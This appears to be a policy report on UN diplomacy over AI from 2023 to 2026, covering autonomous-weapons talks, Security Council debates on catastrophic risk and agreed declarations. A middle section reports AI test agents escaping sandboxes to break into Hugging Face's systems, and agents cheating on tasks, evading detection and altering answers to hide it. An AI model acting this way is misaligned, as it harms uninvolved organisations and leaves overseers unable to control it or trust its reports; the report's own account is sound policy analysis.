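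This was an achievement after nine years in which the group had never agreed on a set of elements, but Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down and blames American and Russian amendments. The 76 states counted by Automated Decision Research had endorsed earlier drafts, none later than 31 August, so their support does not necessarily extend to the final September text. Treaty supporters nevertheless adopted that text as their starting point, probably because it was the only one that Russia and the United States had also accepted.

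### Votes in New York

In 2023, Austria and other supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons brought the subject to the UN General Assembly as a second route to an agreement. The First Committee has voted on it every year since.

| Year | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main request | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
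| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Completing the elements, with a view to future negotiations | Russia and the United States among them |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly adopted the 2023 text by 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions, the 2024 text by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and the 2025 text by 164 to 6. The figures for the vote of 29 October 2026 come from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots reported the same number of supporters in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

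The requests became more demanding each year, yet the share of voting states in favour stayed between 91 and 93 per cent. On nuclear weapons, support fell from 159 states to 122 as the texts moved from expressing concern towards a ban. The difference is probably due to the CCW's role rather than to governments being more convinced about autonomous weapons. Every one of these resolutions left the CCW in charge of any treaty, so a government could vote for negotiations in New York knowing that Russia could stop them in Geneva.

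Events in November support this explanation. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules at the review conference (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Of these six, only the United States and Israel had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier.

The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Trump. The resolution had also become more demanding, but few other governments changed sides over it, so the change of administration is the more likely reason for the US shift.

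### Proposals before the review conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the review conference of 16 to 20 November had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal, which was for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They listed no prohibitions and said only that negotiators should build on what the expert group had agreed in September.

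On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a compromise. It kept the goal of a draft protocol but allowed 15 days of meetings in each of two years, with a 2028 deadline. Norway wanted a strong mandate that covered prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt wanted a fixed timetable. Belgium warned that failure would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW, which had produced no new protocol since 2003.

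Russia and the United States preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command that same month. European governments were divided. Four were on the list of seven or close to it in outlook. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Public opinion was less divided. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty, although the institute was campaigning for one and respondents gave up nothing by supporting it.

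### The conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia began by contesting procedure. The day before the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. It also kept observers out, and delegates continued in informal meetings to get around the veto. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

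Guterres told the delegates by video that "even war has limits" and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. In 2023 he had called for governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, but six weeks before leaving office he was asking them to start work on one.

By the middle of the week, the majority for a binding instrument looked strong. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, and about a dozen supported the faster one-year timetable. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year. But no delegation could put the matter to a vote, and from Thursday almost every draft was weaker than the one before. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty group Lex International, gives the most detailed account.

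| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
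| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, though some suspected that this was a tactic. If the report was true, better arguments in the room could not have helped, because the head of the delegation was not free to agree.

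The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law and report in 2028.

### Progress or collapse

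Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament machinery still worked. The wording partly supports this view, because governments had asked the expert group for "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now asked for the instrument itself, with a date. Russia had begun the week by blocking the agenda and the United States had wanted five years of work on guidelines alone, but neither got what it first proposed.

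Campaigners saw the outcome as a collapse. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Tegmark called it an "empty agreement". Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when the nuclear ban was adopted and later founded Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Campaigners had lost the word "negotiate", the goal of a protocol and any mention of prohibitions. The instrument's legal force was still undecided, as it had been in 2023, and Russia's hard fight over one verb suggested that it did not regard "elaborate" as a promise.

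Both camps probably exaggerate how much depended on that night. Løvold complains that the mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. They would have had the same veto under the Peruvian proposal, because the CCW parties would still have needed consensus to adopt any protocol. A stronger mandate would have provided a public commitment and a clear test. If Russia had agreed to negotiate a protocol by 2028 and then blocked it, everybody would have known that the CCW had failed. Under the present wording, the parties could adopt voluntary guidelines in 2028 and describe that as success.

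The softer mandate also makes the next decision harder for treaty supporters because they cannot point to an open failure, as the core groups on landmines and cluster munitions did. A government that prefers to wait can accurately say that the CCW is still working on an instrument.

### Leaving the convention

Løvold and Tegmark both want willing states to pursue the issue outside the Convention. Tegmark asked them to take it "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which suggests the General Assembly, though the institute did not specify a procedure.

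One route would begin inside the CCW, where Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views and, if a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agrees, call a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August in case consensus failed. A majority is within reach, since 70 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that its veto applied there too, and the dispute might take up the whole first session.

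Governments could avoid that problem by negotiating a separate treaty at a conference that decides by a two-thirds vote, as they did for landmines and nuclear weapons. No single state could block such a treaty, and it might contain stronger rules, including the ban on targeting people that the CCW text lacks. Stop Killer Robots argues that states which still value international law must go ahead even if others refuse.

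Supporters of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would lose the participation of the states whose weapons worry them most. Defenders of the CCW value it because Russia, China, the United States, Israel and Ukraine all belong to it. Even modest rules that these governments accept may change more weapons than strict rules that they ignore. Several European governments would also face the choice that Norway and Sweden faced over the nuclear ban, between a treaty they sympathise with and military cooperation with the United States. The pressure might be weaker this time, because no ally's defence yet depends on autonomous weapons as NATO's depends on nuclear ones, although that difference shrinks with each year of fighting in Ukraine.

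Russia and the United States would lose less from a treaty negotiated outside the CCW than their resistance suggests, since it could not bind them without their consent. But they would lose control over the definitions. A treaty that described some autonomous weapons as unlawful could embarrass their manufacturers and complicate joint operations with states that joined it, which is what American officials feared about the nuclear ban in 2016. Keeping the subject in the CCW protects them from this and has few drawbacks for them.

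Stigma is also harder to create for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. Anyone can photograph a mine or a cluster bomblet, but an army can deny that a drone chose its own target, and its enemies may be unable to prove otherwise. A treaty could still oblige its members to control the companies, exports and components within their own territory. Those controls would be useful against the small groups Hehir has in mind, whatever the great powers did.

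The October vote does not show how many states would negotiate without Russia and the United States, because the 163 governments asked the CCW to negotiate and did not have to say whether they would go ahead without those two countries. The seven states that made the October proposal could find out by putting that question to the First Committee in the autumn of 2027, a year before the expert group is due to report.

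## Warnings of AI catastrophe in United Nations debates, 2023–2026

While the CCW parties were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, the UN Security Council began to hear a different warning, that people might lose control of AI altogether. The Council held four formal meetings on AI, in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. At the first, a Chinese scientist spoke of human extinction, but most of the governments that spoke after him talked about disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computers. At the fourth meeting, two months later, the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic warned of a danger to all of humanity, and Britain's foreign secretary said they were right.

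### Who spoke, and who invited them

The government holding the Security Council's monthly presidency chooses the theme of a meeting on AI and invites the outside experts. Britain called the first meeting and the United States the second (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). South Korea and France called the next two.

Britain invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. South Korea invited Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. France invited Bengio again in 2026, along with three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zeng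 warned of extinction, and LeCun dismissed the idea seventeen months later. That difference probably reflects whom the hosts chose to invite more than any change in expert opinion.

The table sorts the main speakers by what they stressed, though many mentioned several dangers. Its sources are official records and UN press summaries for the first three meetings and news reports for the fourth.

| Meeting | Extinction or loss of control | Present harms or misuse | The Council, or any UN body, is the wrong place |
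|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zeng, Guterres, China, Mozambique | Clark, United States, Britain, France, Ecuador, Ghana | Brazil; Russia, on autonomous weapons |
| December 2024 | South Korea, Slovenia | Guterres, Li, United States, Britain, France, China, Algeria, Sierra Leone, Guyana | Russia |
| September 2025 | Bengio, South Korea | Guterres, Algeria, Somalia, Sierra Leone, Pakistan, Russia | United States |
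| September 2026 | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Britain, France | Delangue | United States |

### Forecasts, 2023–2025

According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life or death are, and nobody had found a way to protect people from this. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humankind. He thought a solution might take decades, but he only asked the Council to consider a working group of experts.

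Guterres was more careful, citing the warning by AI's own creators of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" without endorsing it. He based the UN's mandate on its Charter's promise to protect succeeding generations, and he welcomed proposals for a new UN body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he said AI would be harder to control than nuclear material because powerful models were already available to the public, they could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies were leading the work.

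Among governments, China came closest to describing a loss of control over AI. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not run away "like a wild horse" and that humankind must be able to press a pause button at critical moments, but he did not specify who would press it or what would count as a critical moment.

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, made the most specific proposal. He said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN press office's summary from that day, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, left out this condition. In the summary, Gonçalves notes "credible evidence" of a real risk and therefore wants an agreement. A researcher who relied on it would count Mozambique as a government that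 already believed the warning. When Mozambique next spoke on the subject, in December 2024, it asked for binding rules on AI in armed conflict and did not repeat the proposal.

In 2023, the United States, Britain and France spoke mainly about misuse of AI. The American delegate listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, and said no state should use AI to censor or repress people. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, worried that AI could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, but he spent more time on its benefits. France talked about cyberattacks and the law on autonomous weapons.

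At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting*, in December 2024, LeCun told members there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" and said those systems could not really reason or plan. He expected machines to surpass human intellect eventually, but said they would "do our bidding and remain under our control" because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's. Unlike his claim about current systems, this was a forecast, and it was no better supported than Zeng's. He did not explain how engineers would build guardrails that a more intelligent system could not get around.

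Two members disagreed with him. South Korea's ambassador said that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Slovenia's delegate called AI an existential threat, borrowing the phrase from Guterres, and said the risks were not "speculative or distant". Her evidence, the reported use of AI to pick targets in crowded parts of Gaza, supported a humanitarian argument rather than an extinction one.

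In September 2025 Bengio told the Council that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners or become a beloved companion. He also recalled that the UN's main concern when it was founded was the new threat of nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, expected a flood of "super-powerful AI" but saw resilience as the answer, which he defines in the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) as learning to use these tools and embedding them safely in society.

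The United States gave the sharpest reply. Its representative said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Nine months earlier, under President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had told the same Council that its members should help set and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. As with the votes on autonomous weapons, the change to the Trump administration explains the reversal better than any statement by scientists.

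### Two ways of objecting to the forum

Brazil and Russia both doubted that the Security Council should handle AI, for different reasons. Brazil's ambassador argued in 2023 that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that members should not "overly securitize" it by concentrating the discussion in the Council. He preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Brazil has no permanent seat on the Council, so this would have given it a lasting say.

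Russia said in 2023 that debating autonomous weapons in the Council duplicated work elsewhere. By December 2024 it objected to the subject as a whole, arguing that AI was a global issue that fifteen members should not discuss on everyone's behalf. It suggested sending the military questions to the CCW's expert group, while calling it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. Russia can block a decision in either the Council or the CCW, so moving the discussion to the more inclusive forum would not reduce its power to stop an agreement. It used that power in Geneva in November 2026 to weaken the expert group's new mandate.

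Switzerland and Slovenia replied in 2024 that the two kinds of forum could work together. The Assembly would develop general principles, and the Council would consider how AI affected the wars and peacekeeping missions already on its agenda.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep software from reaching anything outside, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software.

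Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation and had recklessly discounted evidence that they were not, but had not tried to conceal anything. Bengio described worse behaviour that summer, saying that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating.

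These incidents supplied evidence for a part of the argument that had previously rested on theory and laboratory tests. Agents had acted against instructions and outside the environment their makers had built for them, and had broken into the computers of a company that had nothing to do with the test. LeCun's statement that AI systems could not really reason or plan was out of date. But arguing from a computer intrusion to human extinction still requires a forecast about far more capable systems. Gonçalves had asked for credible evidence of an existential risk, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether the incidents provided it.

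The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the panel warned in a brief on 21 September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face break-in as the recent example. Because governments had set up the panel themselves, its brief had a standing that no company's warning could have. But the brief was less independent of the other warnings than it may have looked, since Bengio also briefed the Security Council two days later.

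### Leaders at the General Assembly

World leaders gathered in New York that week for the General Assembly's annual debate. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes AI's prominence there to the summer's incidents and warnings from company insiders.

Guterres had already named loss of control over AI among the current existential threats to humanity on 16 September, according to *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. In 2023 he had attributed such fears to AI's creators, and his warnings in 2024 and 2025 about leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm were mainly about weapons. This time he went further by making the claim himself, about AI in general.

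In his farewell address to the Assembly on 22 September, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. Pacing concerns how fast companies develop powerful systems, while a ban on killer robots concerns what armies may use, so a government could accept either without the other. The Associated Press combined both appeals into a single contrast with Trump's enthusiasm in the headline of *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), and described the leaders' visions as straight out of comic books.

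Autonomous weapons had reportedly already killed people. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote Kentaro Toyama, an American professor of information technology, on a Russian drone that had killed three Ukrainians in August after apparently choosing its own target. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happened on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then.

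Trump spoke on the same day as Guterres. He praised AI as "superintelligence" and said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while trying to win the race with China. This is the security argument, and it fits Sears's account of how great-power rivalry defeats efforts to protect humanity. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland instead pressed for stronger controls, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared the day before that AI must stay under human control.

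### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

Stanciuc reports that the next day's meeting was the Council's first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In 2025 Bengio had described what AI might do within a decade, but *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* opens with what AI agents had already done, actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists; the concentration of power; and loss of control.

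He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then safe to deploy. He also asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for compulsory liability insurance. He rejected the companies' claim that competition left them no choice, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." According to Sputnik, Amodei had called for a global slowdown eleven days earlier, and Altman had supported the idea.

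Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

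Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI" and asked for common standards and rapid incident reports. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Taken literally, this would be the most demanding rule anyone proposed that day. Bengio had just told the same meeting that the companies had no convincing technical solutions. If Bengio was right, Altman's rule would require OpenAI to stop building its most powerful systems.

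Delangue, speaking for the company that had been attacked, argued instead that the event showed a need for more openness, including an obligation on companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also warned against fear-based narratives, and thought that describing AI as a person or with science-fiction imagery could frighten the public without helping anyone decide what to do.

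France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. He said governments must now regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the company heads were admitting they could not be left to prevent a disaster by themselves, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027.

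Both governments had spoken mostly about misuse and opportunity in the first two meetings. The break-in is a plausible reason for the change, but there could also be others. Britain had a different foreign secretary, and France had chosen a theme and briefers that encouraged this kind of speech.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to build a new global governance structure. In 2025 the American delegation had dismissed existential risks as a fixation, but Kratsios, at least in the words that Borenstein and Peltz quote, rejected the remedy without disputing the danger. The nuclear-armed states had answered the humanitarian initiative in much the same way. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

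The two countries were closer on how to handle AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week that they had discussed a "notification mechanism" for those affecting national security. This resembles part of what Altman and Amodei requested, but it would be between two rivals, with no role for the UN. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been excluded.

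### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that says its product might endanger humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It may expect to help write the rules, and to meet them more easily than a small competitor could. Clark, speaking for Anthropic in 2023, raised part of this problem when he said that governments without their own means of testing AI risked "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it.

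In 2026 Bengio said he understood why many people took the warnings for a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The Hugging Face incident supports him, because the victim compiled its own timeline and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products. The licences and compulsory insurance he proposed would also be expensive for the largest companies, but might favour them over smaller rivals that could not afford either. The objection therefore still has some force against the remedies, even if the danger is real.

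Commercial interests can also favor reassurance. When LeCun told the Council there was no existential risk, he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and he asked governments not to hinder such models. Delangue's company depends on developers sharing models, and he too wanted more sharing. Discounting every speaker with something to sell would therefore mean discounting the reassurances as well as the warnings. The better test is whether people outside the company can check the claim, which was possible for the break-in but is not yet possible for extinction.

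### Do they push aside harms that already exist?

African ministers at the 2025 debate had more immediate worries. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He said the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called the subject visceral for Africans, who he said had suffered after every critical invention, including gunpowder. For these governments, a debate about a future superintelligence could take up time and money they needed for computers, training and protection from disinformation.

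Other members had similar concerns. Guyana wanted a global fund to help developing countries use AI safely, and Pakistan's defence minister said autonomous munitions had already been used in its conflict with India that year. In 2023, Guterres had also listed discrimination and authoritarian surveillance before existential risks.

Clark answered the objection by saying that governments should deal with existing problems while building the capacity to monitor and respond to future ones. He argued that the two tasks might go together because there were no agreed methods for testing advanced AI for discrimination, misuse or safety, and a government that learned to test for one would be better able to test for the others. This argument is persuasive for bias, which is a property of the system itself. It is much less persuasive for surveillance, because a police state can use a system that works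 exactly as intended, or for access, which depends on money and electricity.

The objection that talk of catastrophe crowds out other subjects fits the 2026 meeting better than the first three, where extinction took up a few sentences in hours of speeches about development, disinformation and war. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press quoted any African or Latin American member in its report on the 2026 meeting, and Xinhua covered only the speeches of Bengio and the company heads. Bengio partly addressed the poorer countries' complaint by including concentrated power among his three threats, but he did not discuss bias or access.

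### Do they license control by a few states?

If AI is as dangerous as the atomic bomb, governments may conclude that only a few trusted states should have the most powerful versions, much as the NPT of 1968 restricted nuclear weapons to a few states. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused the United States of something like this in December 2024, saying its plans for the meeting amounted to international rules that would exempt some states and industries. China made a similar complaint, saying that AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group". Both governments have their own ambitions in AI, and Russia was then objecting to American sanctions on its technology companies.

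Kabba's version is harder to discount, because Sierra Leone has no advanced AI industry to protect. He wanted a global framework to limit what "a few countries and private companies" could do to everyone else. The United States, by contrast, argued in 2025 that too much regulation would itself centralise power and make it more likely that somebody would use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

The speakers who warned of catastrophe answered that they wanted wider participation. Bengio said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", and that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei's verification systems would, in principle, let states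 check what the leading developers were doing. But Bengio did not say which body would issue his licences. If national regulators issued them, most of the important decisions would stay in the United States and China, where the leading companies are.

Another answer, from LeCun and Delangue, was to spread the technology itself. LeCun wanted data centres around the world to train a free common model together. Delangue said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and that open models would reduce it. Sharing would give Algeria or Guyana more independence from American and Chinese companies. It would also make the models available to people who wanted to misuse them, and a developer cannot take back a model once it is freely available. Clark had pointed out in 2023 that a system able to explain biology might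 also help someone make a biological weapon.

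## The wording on AI risk that governments have agreed to, 2023–2026

Each government that joins a declaration accepts every sentence in it, so a declaration is harder to write than a Security Council speech, in which a speaker can warn of almost anything without anyone else's agreement. Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments agreed on seven prominent texts about AI in general, and none of them mentions extinction. Only one contains the word "catastrophic" and only one the phrase "loss of control". Another doesn't contain the word "risk" at all.

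### Bletchley Park, 2023

In May 2023 several hundred scientists and company heads, including Altman and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration.

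In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do something its makers did not want. This wording is mild compared with Zeng's warning to the Security Council four months earlier. "Catastrophic" is also broad enough that a government could sign with a huge cyberattack in mind and still dismiss the risk of extinction. The sentence just before the one on catastrophic harm names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries.

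At Bletchley, governments promised only to study shared risks, write their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They accepted that national approaches might differ, and they encouraged but did not require companies to be open about their safety plans. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers described the control problem more specifically, as the risk that models might deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

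### The General Assembly, 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, without a vote. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

The UN General Assembly's draft *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Governments recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could slow development, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, entrench discrimination, spread false information and weaken human rights. They mentioned accidents last, without indicating how large one might be.

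The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, sounded bolder when she introduced the resolution. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes her saying that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". But her example was deepfakes (faked pictures and recordings), which could damage political debate. She seems to have used "existential" to mean "very serious", so a researcher who searched speeches for the word would probably misclassify hers.

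The resolution's strongest request is that states stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. Governments also encouraged testing before release and better incident reporting. In 2026, leaders asked for much the same two measures, this time because they worried about losing control of AI.

Six months later, in the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, governments recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". That phrase could cover both extinction and lesser harms, such as children's dependence on their phones. On AI specifically, they wrote about its effects on sustainable development and on "the well-being and rights of individuals".

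The Compact mattered more for its commitments to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Assembly settled the details in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel has 40 members, and its main task is to assess existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). This bland instruction allowed the panel to warn in September 2026 that safeguards were unravelling, although governments had not agreed to any such statement themselves.

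A July 2025 draft of the panel's terms limited both bodies to non-military AI (UN, 2025), as the Compact had. UN texts therefore treat military and non-military AI separately, even though the same model can be used for both. If a company and an army each lost control of the same model, the two accidents would fall under different sets of resolutions.

### Paris and New Delhi, 2025–2026

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and widened the subject from safety to "action". There, 58 countries signed a statement supporting open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and warning against concentrated markets, according to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). They commended the earlier summits' work on safety, but the danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to reliable information. Krishnamurthy (2025) writes in *AI Action Summit* that discussion of AI risks was sidelined.

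China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, which came out a day after it was expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries include seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Pakistan and North Korea.

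The New Delhi text is the only one without the word "risk". At Bletchley, governments had written that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The sentences are so similar that the drafters may well have adapted the older one, replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and removing the urgency. Elsewhere in the New Delhi text, where the word "voluntary" appears ten times in all, governments mostly took note of schemes for sharing AI tools, training workers and saving energy.

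### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a smaller group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has fewer than 300 words and 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so press reports of 21 or 22 countries probably counted signatories.

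Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, is first on the list. In 2012 he had announced the Oslo conference on nuclear weapons. He launched the Call with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and the list is roughly alphabetical after Norway and Finland.

The leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models, the most capable ones, "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They did not say who was at risk or how severe the harm might be. They cited as evidence AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, but named no company.

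The leaders attributed the larger fear to leading scientists and executives, who they said were warning that AI might develop faster than people could manage the risks. A prime minister who doubted the warning could still sign that sentence, because scientists and executives had undeniably issued it. Guterres had protected himself in the same way in 2023. In their own name, the leaders wrote that industry, governments and society must act now to address the risks and strengthen oversight, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

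They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

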